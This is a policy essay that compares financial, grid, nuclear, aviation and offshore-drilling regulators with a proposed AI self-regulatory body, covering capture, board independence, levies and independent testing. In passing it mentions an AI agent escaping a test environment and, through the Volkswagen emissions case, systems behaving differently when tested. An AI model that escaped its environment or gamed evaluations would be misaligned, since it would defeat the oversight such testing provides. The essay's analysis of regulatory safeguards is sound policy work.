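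From 1991 to 1994, the NASD brought only six cases against market makers for refusing to honour their own quotes, among firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, which included the largest. It brought 13 in 1995, after it learned that the SEC was concerned. The increase fits DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty's model, which predicts that an SRO will enforce its rules more when it expects the government to step in.

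But the government was slow too. In 1963 an SEC study found dealers dishonouring quotes and blackballing one another. The agency opened its formal inquiry into Nasdaq only in autumn 1994, after the academic study, newspaper investigations and several lawsuits. In its report, the SEC acknowledged that it shared responsibility for overseeing the market.

Outsiders exposed the convention because they could study Nasdaq's price quotes. AI labs publish no comparable record of their safety tests, so a similar convention among them could last much longer.

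### What changed after the scandal

The NASD moved its regulatory work into a separate subsidiary and gave non-industry members a majority on its main board. Its member committees lost the power to block disciplinary cases, and it agreed to bring in professional hearing officers. It also promised to spend an extra $100 million over five years on surveillance, examinations and enforcement.

The SEC also changed the trading rules. From 1997 dealers had to display customers' orders that offered better prices than their own, so ordinary investors could compete with them directly. Spreads fell by roughly 30 percent as the new rules took effect. Because the reforms came so close together, it is hard to say how much the new board contributed. The trading rules are the more obvious cause, since dealers could no longer hide customers' better-priced orders.

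Neither set of reforms fully ended the problem. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) studied Nasdaq after the new rules and found that dealers used odd price fractions more often when they could quote anonymously. Dealers who had to show their names apparently still feared retaliation. In 2005 the SEC again criticised the NASD's oversight of Nasdaq. The NASD finished selling its stake in Nasdaq in 2006, and a year later it merged with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm to become FINRA.

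Thomas argues that a new SRO can learn from such scandals. An AI body could start with an independent majority, which the NASD got only after 57 years. Copying the rule that exposed dealers' prices would be harder, because some safety tests have to stay secret.

### How both regulators missed Madoff

Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, confessed in December 2008 to running a Ponzi scheme, in which he paid earlier investors with money from later ones. His customers' statements showed about $65 billion that did not exist.

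FINRA and the NASD had examined Madoff's brokerage regularly for years. The fraud was in his investment advisory business, which FINRA had no authority to regulate. But a special committee of FINRA's board concluded in 2009 that examiners had come across facts that deserved further inquiry.

The SEC had more authority and clearer warnings. Its inspector general counted six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008, and five examinations or investigations. A 2005 memo from the financial analyst Harry Markopolos listed about 30 warning signs. In 2006 Madoff gave SEC investigators his account number at the clearing house that records share ownership. Nobody asked the clearing house whether the account held the shares he claimed to own.

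Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud shows a similar pattern. From 2003 to 2005, at least five sources told FINRA's predecessor that his certificates of deposit might be fraudulent. Staff in the SEC's Fort Worth office had suspected a Ponzi scheme since 1997, but the fraud continued until 2009.

FINRA's failures therefore don't prove that a public agency would do better than an AI SRO. A second regulator won't necessarily catch what the first one misses, because both may rely on the same documents. The SEC had Madoff's name, a detailed complaint and his account number, but it lacked an independent check. His case is therefore weak support for Thomas's suggestion that a small industry would be easier to watch because Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers. For AI, an independent check would mean rerunning some tests on the model itself instead of reading the lab's report.

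### Advisers who break the rules again

Most misconduct in finance is smaller than Madoff's and common enough to measure. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used FINRA's public database to study about 1.2 million people who worked as financial advisers in the United States between 2005 and 2015. They counted regulatory penalties, certain criminal cases, dismissals after allegations of wrongdoing, and customer complaints that ended in a settlement or an award.

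About 7 percent of advisers had a misconduct record, and at some of the largest firms the share was above 15 percent. Around a third of those with a record had offended more than once. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

About half of advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those found another job in the industry within a year. They tended to join firms that employed more people with misconduct records. Misconduct was also more common in counties with many elderly or less educated residents. Some firms therefore seem to rely on customers who do not check an adviser's history.

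The study shows that FINRA let many people whose records predicted further trouble stay in the industry. However, a settlement does not prove that an adviser did anything wrong. The study also has no comparison group of similar advisers under direct government regulation, so it cannot show whether the SEC would have done better alone.

FINRA has since gained the power to label its riskiest firms "restricted" and make them set money aside. A firm that meets the criteria for the first time gets one chance to avoid the label by cutting staff, which may remove some brokers with bad records.

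#### Erased complaints

Customers can look up an adviser's past in FINRA's database, but advisers can ask arbitrators to erase a complaint. FINRA's rules allow this only in cases such as when the allegation is false or clearly mistaken. But customers who had already settled had little reason to oppose these requests, and arbitrators granted about nine in ten or more in settled cases from 2007 to 2011, according to a study by the Public Investors Arbitration Bar Association, which represents investors' lawyers.

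In *Deleting Misconduct* (2021), Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob examined thousands of requests to erase complaints from brokers' records. Brokers who had a complaint erased were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit misconduct later, so the process was removing information that future customers could have used.

Since October 2023, an adviser who asks to have a complaint removed from their record, separately from a customer's case, has needed the unanimous agreement of three specially qualified arbitrators, and state regulators can take part. An AI body would face the same temptation to clear records if labs could ask it to remove a failed test or a reported accident. The safest rule would be to keep the original entry and add the lab's correction.

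### The electricity grid

Power companies founded the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) as a voluntary body in 1968, three years after a blackout across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. It wrote standards for running the grid but could not fine companies that ignored them.

On 14 August 2003, several high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and shut down. An alarm system had failed, so operators at the power company FirstEnergy did not realise how serious the problem was. The blackout spread through eight states and Ontario and cut off power to about 50 million people. A joint US-Canadian task force found that FirstEnergy and others had violated NERC's voluntary standards. Its first recommendation was to make the standards compulsory and back them with penalties.

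NERC had asked Congress for binding rules before the blackout. Congress passed a law providing for them in 2005, and in 2006 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission chose NERC as the official reliability body. The commission reviewed 107 proposed standards and approved 83, but ordered improvements to 56 of those. The first binding standards took effect in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

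#### Results since 2007

NERC soon used its new powers. In 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a blackout the year before. Trees growing into major lines helped start the 2003 blackout but now rarely cause outages. North America had no uncontrolled blackout of similar size in the two decades after 2003.

That is encouraging, though such blackouts were rare before 2007 as well. Companies also installed better monitoring equipment, and because the standards apply across the grid, researchers have no exempt companies for comparison. The clearest evidence for binding rules is the 2003 investigation, which traced the disaster partly to breaches that NERC had no power to punish.

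#### Slow rules for cold weather

In February 2011 freezing weather shut down power plants across Texas and the Southwest. NERC and the commission investigated together and recommended that plants prepare better for winter. NERC then published a voluntary guideline. Another cold spell caused widespread plant failures in 2018, and the report on it called for a binding standard.

The standard was still unfinished in February 2021, when a winter storm cut power to more than 4.5 million homes and businesses in Texas and killed 246 people by the state's count. The commission approved the first binding cold-weather rules that August, ten years after the original report, and they took effect in 2023. The commission approved stricter versions in 2023 and 2024 but told NERC to tighten them further, partly because the exceptions for plant owners were too loose.

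Industry votes are one reason for such delays. A proposed standard normally needs a two-thirds majority in a weighted ballot of power companies, large customers and other groups before it goes to NERC's independent trustees. Companies that would have to pay for new equipment can vote against the standard. But the federal commission and the Texas authorities, which had received the same warning in 2011, also failed to make winter preparation compulsory in time.

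NERC moved much faster when the commission ordered it to write a standard. After gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California, in 2013, the commission gave NERC 90 days to propose a rule on physical security, and NERC met the deadline. The commission had the power to order a standard throughout the decade of delay on cold weather, which suggests that an AI supervisor should be required, rather than merely allowed, to set deadlines after a serious warning.

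### How far this applies to AI

Thomas says that the SEC has reviewed self-regulation several times and concluded that its expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh the risk of capture. The agency has a stake in that judgement, because without FINRA it would have to supervise thousands of brokers itself. Even if the SEC is right about brokers, an SRO would have a harder job in AI than in finance.

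#### A dozen members

FINRA can expel a small brokerage with little effect on its budget or the market. An AI body that suspended one of a dozen labs would be acting against a large share of its industry, and perhaps against a supplier to the government that supervises the body. Thomas accepts that having so few members would concentrate power, and recommends independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and a supervisor willing to intervene.

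A small group can also enforce a harmful convention more easily. The Nasdaq convention survived among 512 market-making firms, even though a dealer could gain business by breaking it. Traders enforced it with phone calls and refusals to deal. AI labs depend on one another for investment, computing power and goodwill, so a lab that pushed for a stricter test might have more to lose than a trader who broke the convention.

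#### Rare disasters

Thousands of cases of broker misconduct are recorded each year, enough to show whether a rule is working. An AI body might have no catastrophes to count, and so be unable to test its rules this way.

Suppose a dozen labs each release two models a year, and a weak test leaves a 0.1 percent chance that any one release causes a catastrophe. The chance of no catastrophe in ten years, or 240 releases, would be about 79 percent. If a better test cut the risk per release to 0.01 percent, that chance would be about 98 percent. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be likely with either test, and the labs could cite it as proof that the weak one worked.

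The grid is a closer comparison, since large blackouts are also rare. Grid engineers can learn from small failures, such as a line that touches a tree without causing a blackout. An AI body could study near misses in the same way, provided labs had to report them. But studying how an AI agent escaped a test environment may not help much in estimating the risk of a biological attack.

#### Unfinished tests

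An examiner can check from trading records whether a broker honoured a quoted price, and FINRA uses cloud computing to analyse very large sets of such data. Nobody has an equally reliable measure of whether an AI model would deceive its users or help a beginner make a weapon. Examiners would therefore be judging AI labs' compliance with tests that might be wrong.

Better science would not remove every delay. Engineers knew how to protect power plants from frost long before 2011, but the binding rule still took a decade.

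### Should Congress copy FINRA?

Steele, a former Treasury official, and the Cato Institute have very different politics, but both doubt that Congress should simply copy FINRA. Steele worries about a system that favours a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. The Roosevelt Institute's *The Art of Evading Regulation* (2026) quotes his view that self-regulation can be "a small part of a broader regulatory framework" but cannot replace one.

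Thomas could reply that a supervised SRO is part of a broader framework, because the supervisor approves its rules and can punish labs directly, but the Nasdaq case supports Steele. The NASD had a supervisor with strong legal powers, yet the correction began with academics, journalists and private lawsuits, and the Justice Department investigated alongside the SEC. An AI law that created an SRO but shielded its members from lawsuits or state regulators would remove some of the people most likely to notice the SRO's failures.

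The Cato Institute, wary of growing federal control, objects to a single body that writes standards, investigates labs, judges disputes and blocks models. It proposes that Congress instead charter several private bodies, each covering one danger and answering to an existing agency. One for cyberattacks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would decide which models count as frontier and set a minimum level of testing for all of them. The government would either impose penalties itself or promptly review those imposed by the private bodies.

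The NASD's history supports separating these functions, since the same members helped write rules, approved prosecutions and judged the cases. Specialist agencies might also be better able to tell when a test is too easy. Thomas argues, however, that committees of several agencies have proved cumbersome, and a frontier model's dangers are hard to assign to separate agencies. A model that broke into a laboratory's computers to obtain a virus's genetic sequence would concern both of Cato's example bodies, and no agency is obviously responsible for loss of human control.

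The Cato paper also proposes that evaluators compete, with public performance measures and audits of one another's work. It acknowledges that labs might seek out the most lenient evaluator, and relies on the federal minimum to prevent this. That minimum would have to be strict from the start, because evaluators competing for labs' business would have little reason to exceed it. Thomas points out that similar schemes would also burden the government, whose experts would have to develop and run their own tests to know whether private auditors produce valid results.

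## Government agencies told both to promote and to regulate an industry

A government agency's legal duties can push it toward weak safety rules, even though it has no member firms to vote for them. Three American agencies and one Japanese agency had to help an industry grow while policing its safety. In each case, a disaster or public scandal led to reform, though some of the reforms changed little.

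### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies. It made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible both for encouraging the new industry and for protecting the public from its hazards. The AEC also built the country's nuclear weapons.

The AEC's interest in promotion affected what it told the public. In 1964 and 1965 scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory updated an earlier study of the possible effects of a major reactor accident and found that the disaster area might be as large as Pennsylvania. The AEC did not release their work until 1973, after critics of nuclear power demanded it.

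A more damaging dispute concerned emergency cooling, which floods a reactor's core with water if a pipe breaks. In 1970 and 1971 engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model, and most of the water escaped through the break before reaching the core. The AEC had already licensed many reactors on the assumption that emergency cooling would work.

Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), also controlled its budget for safety research. He thought engineers had largely solved the safety problems of existing reactors, and he favoured spending on a new type, the breeder. At public hearings that began in January 1972, experts from the AEC's own laboratories said they doubted the agency's cooling rules. The AEC adopted somewhat stricter rules in December 1973.

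Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974. It gave licensing and safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and development to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department. Distrust of the AEC was one reason. The 1973 oil embargo was another, because President Nixon wanted faster approval of new reactors and an agency devoted to energy research.

After the split, the official in charge of building reactors no longer decided how much to spend on checking them. But much of the NRC's staff came from the AEC. The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident found in 1979 that the NRC retained some of the AEC's promotional attitude and focused too much on issuing licences. The NRC then tightened its rules on operator training, control rooms and emergency planning, so the accident may have changed its behaviour more than the split did.

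Larger tests from 1978 suggested that emergency cooling worked better than the critics had feared. The AEC had been lucky, because it had licensed dozens of reactors before this evidence existed.

### The Federal Aviation Administration

Congress created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1958. Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* explains that the agency had to promote civil aviation and regulate air commerce to support both its development and its safety.

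In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Three months earlier, FAA staff had suggested reassessing whether the airline was fit to operate, but the agency let it keep flying under closer inspection. Accident investigators also blamed the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire extinguishers in that type of cargo hold. The investigators had asked for both after a fire in 1988, and the FAA had refused, partly because of the cost.

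The *Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996*, passed that October, has a section headed "Elimination of dual mandate". The law made safety the FAA's highest priority, but the agency must still encourage "the development of civil aeronautics". The legislators who negotiated the final text wrote in their report that they did not intend to change how the FAA worked and mainly wanted to address the public's perception of a conflict.

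The FAA went on treating airlines as customers, and in 2003 it started a formal customer service programme for them. In 2007 an FAA supervisor let Southwest Airlines keep flying dozens of planes that had missed compulsory inspections for cracks.

#### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The FAA has long relied on manufacturers' engineers to check aircraft designs on its behalf. It used to choose these engineers itself, but under a system it created in 2005, an approved company selects and manages them. By the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing had about 1,500 people doing this work, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45.

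Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered software that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software and judged the result "catastrophic". Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency.

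AirInsight quotes the committee's view that this arrangement "creates inherent conflicts of interest". An engineer who reported a problem to the FAA could delay a plane that their employer was rushing to market to compete with a new Airbus model.

FAA managers were also at fault. They overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

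None of this required a legal duty to promote Boeing, because the FAA depended on the company's staff and knowledge, and the 1996 law had not changed that. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that taking back all the delegated work would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

In December 2020, Congress passed a law to tighten supervision of delegation. It requires the FAA to approve the individual engineers who represent the agency, and prohibits companies from interfering with their work. The FAA had also taken over issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX, but in September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again.

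An AI regulator with too few engineers could end up, like the FAA, asking the labs' own staff to certify their models on its behalf. This would bring the labs' conflict of interest into the government.

### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased offshore oil fields, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated drilling safety. Its revenue from all sources was about $13 billion a year. The law required it to support "expeditious and orderly development" of offshore resources while protecting workers and the environment.

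In 1982 the Interior Department was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year in unpaid royalties. It set up the agency mainly to collect them properly, and safety was a secondary concern.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found that demand for revenue and pressure from industry often pushed the agency towards development. Companies persuaded politicians to shorten the time for reviewing drilling plans. They also objected to a proposal to collect more data on offshore incidents, and the White House budget office sided with them because of the cost. As a result, companies had no legal duty to report near misses. Over 20 years, the agency's budget for leasing and regulation stagnated or shrank while deepwater production in the Gulf of Mexico boomed.

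On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and started the largest offshore oil spill in American history. A month later Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would break up the Minerals Management Service (MMS). The Interior Department's *Salazar Divides MMS's Three Conflicting Missions* (2010) assigns leasing, safety and revenue to separate offices. The department finished the division in October 2011.

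#### What the division changed

The leasing and safety bureaus still answered to the same assistant secretary. The spill commission had wanted an independent safety agency inside the department, funded by industry fees and led by a director appointed for five or six years. Its co-chairs thought the actual reform did not go far enough, according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*.

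In *Reform in Real Time*, Christopher Carrigan calls the split largely symbolic. The revenue staff had always worked separately, in Colorado. The leasing and safety staff shared a New Orleans office both before and after the split. Officials identified 49 ways the two bureaus depended on each other, and one said that staff could still "walk down the hall" to discuss a problem.

Carrigan also doubts that the agency's structure explains its priorities. Both political parties wanted more drilling. From 1982 to 1995, agency officials testified at 22 congressional hearings on offshore regulation. From 1996 to 2009 they testified at only one, which was mostly about drilling on land. The number rose to 13 in 2010 and fell to three in 2012. By March 2011, more Americans put economic growth ahead of the environment than just before the spill.

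This is good evidence that reorganisation cannot protect a regulator from politicians who want more of what it regulates. It is weaker evidence against separation, because the bureaus never fully separated. Revenue could still have influenced the agency even if its accountants and inspectors had no contact, since Congress and the White House both wanted the money.

The safety bureau improved slowly. *Oil and Gas Management* (2016), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the bureau was still investigating accidents under procedures from before the spill and had no criteria for choosing between a warning and a fine. In 2015, the bureau had reversed a reform that let environmental staff report to headquarters instead of to regional managers. By 2021, it had carried out all the GAO's recommendations.

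#### The bureaus reunited

On 10 July 2026 the Interior Department put leasing and safety regulation back in one agency. The department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* argues that having two bureaus duplicated managers and computer systems, and that companies' operational failures, rather than the old agency's structure, were the main causes of the 2010 disaster. Revenue collection remains separate, and the safety rules adopted after the spill stay in force.

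BP and its contractors made the fatal mistakes, as the department says, but a safety regulator exists to catch such mistakes. The order also says that the merger will help the administration pursue "energy dominance". *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that former investigators warned of weaker safety oversight. Rep. Jared Huffman's *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026) says that senior Democrats have asked the audit office to examine the decision.

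Staffing may matter at least as much. Northey and Stevenson (2026) found in *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* that both bureaus had lost scores of employees before the merger, while the leasing programme was growing.

### Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency

Japan's nuclear safety regulator, created in 2001, belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between the regulator and the rest of the ministry, so an inspector might later work for colleagues whose job was to get reactors built.

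The safety agency sometimes did promotional work itself. In 2007 it asked an electricity company to find people who would speak in favour of nuclear power at a public meeting.

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut off its power, and three reactors melted down. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident "manmade" in July 2012 and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. The regulator and the company had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to flood the site could cause a total loss of power. The regulator knew that TEPCO had done nothing about the risk but did not order the company to act. It also did not pass on to operators the measures for keeping reactors cool without power that American regulators had adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

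Japan replaced the agency in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, attached to the environment ministry. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent. The law restricts the return of staff to ministries that promote nuclear power, to discourage officials from pleasing future bosses.

The authority wrote stricter rules in 2013 and applied them to existing reactors. Companies closed some older plants for good instead of upgrading them. In November 2024 the authority refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because there might be an active fault beneath it, the first such refusal under the new rules. Japan separated regulation from promotion much more thoroughly than the United States did in its offshore reform, although public anger after the accident would probably have made any regulator stricter.

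The industry ministry has since regained some influence. A 2023 law moved the limit on reactors' operating lives from the authority's legislation to the ministry's, and allowed some reactors to run for more than 60 years. One of the authority's five commissioners voted against the change. The authority still inspects ageing reactors and can keep an unsafe one closed.

### How much a dual mandate explains

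Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?* (2017) challenges the idea that competing duties caused the failures at Fukushima and in the Gulf. Combining duties can also have advantages. In the offshore agency, for example, officials used the same geological studies to help decide which areas to lease and how companies should drill there.

But Carrigan's *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), a study of a broad set of American federal agencies, finds that those with more programmes perform worse. These agencies seem to struggle mainly when their programmes require conflicting attitudes towards the same people or companies. An agency that must help a company sell its product and also decide whether the product is safe faces a great deal of this conflict, far more than one that subsidises farms and inspects bridges.

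The case histories fit this narrower explanation. They also show that separating promotion from regulation works better when it changes who controls budgets and careers, as in Japan, than when it only changes an agency's name.

### The nuclear regulator's new duty

The United States has moved its nuclear regulator, the NRC, part of the way back towards promotion. Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 with support from both parties. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Considering Nuclear Energy's Benefit to Society*, the act required the NRC to add to its mission statement that regulation must be efficient and must not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear technology. The old statement, quoted in World Nuclear News' *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement*, referred to "adequate protection" of the public. The new one still mentions protection but also includes enabling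 the safe use and deployment of nuclear energy.

In May 2025 President Trump went further with an executive order, quoted in an NRC report to Congress, under which the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) gives the NRC 18 months to revise all its regulations and sets an 18-month limit for deciding on applications to build and operate a new reactor. If the NRC misses a deadline, the order limits the fees it can collect, so careful reviews could cost it money.

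A companion order directed the Energy Department to approve some test reactors itself, aiming to have three running by 4 July 2026. The department inherited the AEC's promotional work, so one agency again both promotes and regulates these reactors.

By July 2026 the NRC was writing more than 25 new rules and had until November to finish them, according to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026). Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, told reporters that "we are not going to be an impediment to innovation" (Roll Call, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission updates processes to meet new demands*, 2026). The NRC (2026) says it has become faster "without sacrificing safety".

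There is a reasonable case for these changes. If a regulator delays a safe reactor and a coal plant runs in its place, people die from the pollution, but nobody blames the regulator. A regulator that considers only accidents will therefore be too cautious. The same could happen with AI if safety tests delayed a model that would have helped doctors.

However, a regulator can take benefits into account without having to deliver them. Congress could decide how much risk is acceptable in return for nuclear power or better medicine, and then have the regulator judge only whether a particular reactor or AI model is within that limit. An official whose job includes getting reactors built has a reason to find that a reactor is within the limit. It will take years to see how the new duty affects reactor safety, because serious accidents are rare.

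### Political pressure and members' profit

Neither a dual-mandate agency nor an SRO is neutral, but the pressure on them comes from different places.

| | Dual-mandate agency | SRO |
|---|---|---|
| Who wants leniency | Politicians who want growth, jobs or revenue, and companies that lobby them | Members who want earlier sales and lower costs |
| What decision-makers may gain | Bigger budgets, political favour, a later job in industry | Profits, rising share prices, a career at a member firm |
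| When the pressure eases | When voters or politicians turn against the industry | When members fear paying for each other's accidents |
| What outsiders can see | Records and testimony that the law makes public | What the law or the body's own rules require it to publish |
| Who can replace the leaders | The government, which answers to voters | The members or the board, unless the law gives a supervisor that power |

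A public agency has a clear advantage over a private body like SAFA because its officials do not own the companies they regulate, and voters can eventually remove the politicians who put pressure on them. Much of the evidence against the AEC and the FAA is public because legislators held hearings and could demand documents, and no law provides for the same scrutiny of SAFA.

Political pressure on a government agency can be stronger than members' influence on an SRO. A lab that wants an easier test must persuade the rest of an SRO's board, whereas a president can order an agency to write one. Companies have no vote under direct regulation, but they can still lobby politicians to put pressure on the agency, as the oil companies did to weaken the offshore regulator.

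Nuclear operators have shown that private interest can sometimes support safety. Political interest can too, but in these cases it usually did so after people had died or the public had lost trust.

### The Commerce Department as supervisor

A government supervisor is a poor check on an SRO if it wants the same thing as the members.

Suppose an SRO proposes a weak rule one time in five. If its supervisor had no interest in the industry's growth and let through one in five of those weak rules, only one rule in 25 would end up weak. If the supervisor felt the same pressure as the SRO and let through four in five, about one rule in six would end up weak, even though the supervisor still reviewed every rule.

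The Commerce Department, which houses the testing centre CAISI, has a legal duty to "foster, promote, and develop" American commerce and industry. In July 2025 Trump ordered it to set up a programme to promote exports of American AI. A month later the government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel through the department, which gave the government a direct financial interest in a company that hopes to profit from AI. When the department renamed the centre CAISI in June 2025, it also gave the staff the promotional task of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

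The department would therefore help the same few labs sell their models abroad while deciding whether those models were safe enough to release. Carrigan's 2018 study links this kind of conflict to poor performance.

The department would not necessarily always be lenient. Its June export controls on Anthropic were harsher than anything an SRO had proposed, and officials lifted them after private negotiations. A greater danger than leniency may be that the department bases its decisions on politics instead of test results.

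Thomas considers Commerce the best available choice despite its pro-industry habits, because Commerce's CAISI has the expertise and any supervisor would follow the party in power wherever Congress put it. Gadinis, who wants standards independent of the White House, quotes Trump's claim that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

As Thomas says, moving CAISI to another department would not free it from the White House. But presidents do not decide every case, and a department's ordinary duties affect which officials are promoted and whose objections count. For example, a tester who delays a model may embarrass colleagues who have just sold it to a foreign government.

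Thomas would move CAISI's evaluation staff out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology to form the core of the new supervisor. The institute would continue to set standards and assess foreign rivals' models. The supervisor and the institute would both be in the Commerce Department, a weakness shared by the offshore drilling reform, which separated the safety staff from the leasing staff but left them under one official. An AI supervisor would have more protection if the people who promote AI exports had no say over its budget, appointments or test results.

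### An AI body whose members promote AI

The members of an AI industry body would promote AI as part of their business. Their executives raise billions of dollars by persuading investors that the next model will be better and will arrive soon, and some of those executives would sit on the board that decides whether to allow its release. But the body itself does not need a promotional role, and the record of agencies that both promoted and regulated an industry suggests that it should not have one.

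After Deepwater Horizon, the spill commission advised oil companies to keep their new safety institute separate from the American Petroleum Institute "or any other advocacy or trade association". The companies ignored this advice, and in 2011 the petroleum institute, which was the industry's main lobby group, set up the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation. The brokers' association had a similar conflict when it both owned and policed Nasdaq.

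SAFA could acquire a dual mandate without anyone writing one into its charter. Its founders might ask it to argue against state AI laws, since it would have the experts and the reputation for safety. The government might ask it to help American labs stay ahead of Chinese ones. SAFA might also depend on its certificates as a product. If customers began to demand them, labs that failed a test would lose sales, and SAFA would have a reason to make passing easier if it wanted more labs to join.

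## Safeguards against the conflict, and the alternatives to an industry body

Members can bias an industry body's rules through its board, its money, its staff and the evidence they give it. In July 2026, Thomas published the most detailed plan for preventing this. A week earlier, two former government AI officials and a policy researcher had proposed stricter conditions in a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) article, mostly by suggesting that parts of the work move outside the body.

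### An independent majority on the board

Thomas would give independent governors two or three more seats than industry governors, so they could pass a strict rule even if every lab opposed it. The labs would elect the industry governors jointly instead of appointing one each, which would make it harder for a single lab to push a rule that mainly hurt its rivals.

A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose the independent governors. Each candidate would then need the support of most industry governors and most independent ones, and the supervisor could veto the result. Thomas wants governors the labs will respect, more like activist investors than the Turing Award winners Hassabis had in mind.

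The double vote also lets the labs reject the people meant to restrain them. On a board with 12 independent and 10 industry governors, five industry governors could block any candidate they thought too strict. If three independent governors retired and the industry governors rejected every replacement, industry would gain a majority of 10 to 9. Congress could prevent this by letting the independent governors alone fill any seat that stayed empty for, say, 90 days.

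Government appointment has its own risk. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies, is a private nonprofit that collects compulsory fees, but the SEC appoints its members. In January 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, announced new members. Jacobin's *Donald Trump Is Kneecapping Corporate Oversight* (2026) describes them as Trump loyalists and former executives of the companies they will oversee. Jacobin is a socialist magazine critical of the administration, but the episode shows that secure funding does not protect a board if a president's appointee chooses its members. Under Thomas's plan, only the board could remove a governor. That would prevent a president from removing governors, but it would also make a captured board very hard to replace.

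The CFR paper warns of "composition drift", in which public members gradually acquire conflicts of their own. A retired official might join the board with no ties to AI and later advise a fund that invests in labs. A ban on AI shareholdings and consulting work would prevent the obvious cases.

There is little evidence that an independent majority on the board is enough. The brokers' association got one just as the SEC changed its trading rules, so the effects of the two are hard to separate, and the nuclear institute has done well without one. Gadinis points to OpenAI, whose nonprofit board was supposed to check its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board dismissed him in November 2023, and nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Within five days he was back and most of the directors who had voted against him were gone. An AI body whose members could leave would face similar pressure.

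Independent experts might not represent the public either. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that a few executives and officials are making the important choices in private, although 57 percent of Americans want immediate federal regulation. The CFR proposal would reserve seats for public interest groups and allied governments. Those members might raise harms that engineers had overlooked, but they would need their own technical advisers to challenge a test.

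### A levy on computing power

Thomas's levy on companies that supply computing power would stop labs from threatening to withhold their fees. If spending on AI computing were $400 billion a year, a levy of 0.05 percent would raise $200 million. That would pay for 100 engineers at $1 million each and leave $100 million for computers and other expenses.

The law would have to count computing power that a company supplies to itself. Otherwise Google, which trains its models in its own data centres, could avoid much of the levy while Anthropic paid it on rented machines.

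A levy based on spending would also give the body an interest in the industry's growth. If the body coordinated a slowdown, its income would fall. Thomas proposes a minimum levy, but as a percentage of spending, so the minimum amount would fall too. A minimum budget in dollars would work better.

The levy would not satisfy the CFR proposal, which would keep industry money out of standard-writing and spend it on shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs AI benchmarks. However, neutral funding is hard to find. Congress can cut a public budget, and some of the richest donors have a stake in the labs. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, owns about 26 percent of OpenAI.

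A compulsory levy seems a reasonable compromise, because a lab cannot withhold it in protest. A similar levy on listed companies has funded American accounting standards since 2002. But the SRO's board would still set the budget, subject to the supervisor's approval, so industry governors or the White House could try to keep it small.

Under the CFR proposal, a body without compulsory powers would secure funding and access to models, including those that labs use only internally, through the same multiyear agreement. This would prevent a lab from continuing to pay its dues and claim credit for them while quietly denying testers access.

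### Tests the labs have not seen

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers found the difference by driving the cars on ordinary roads.

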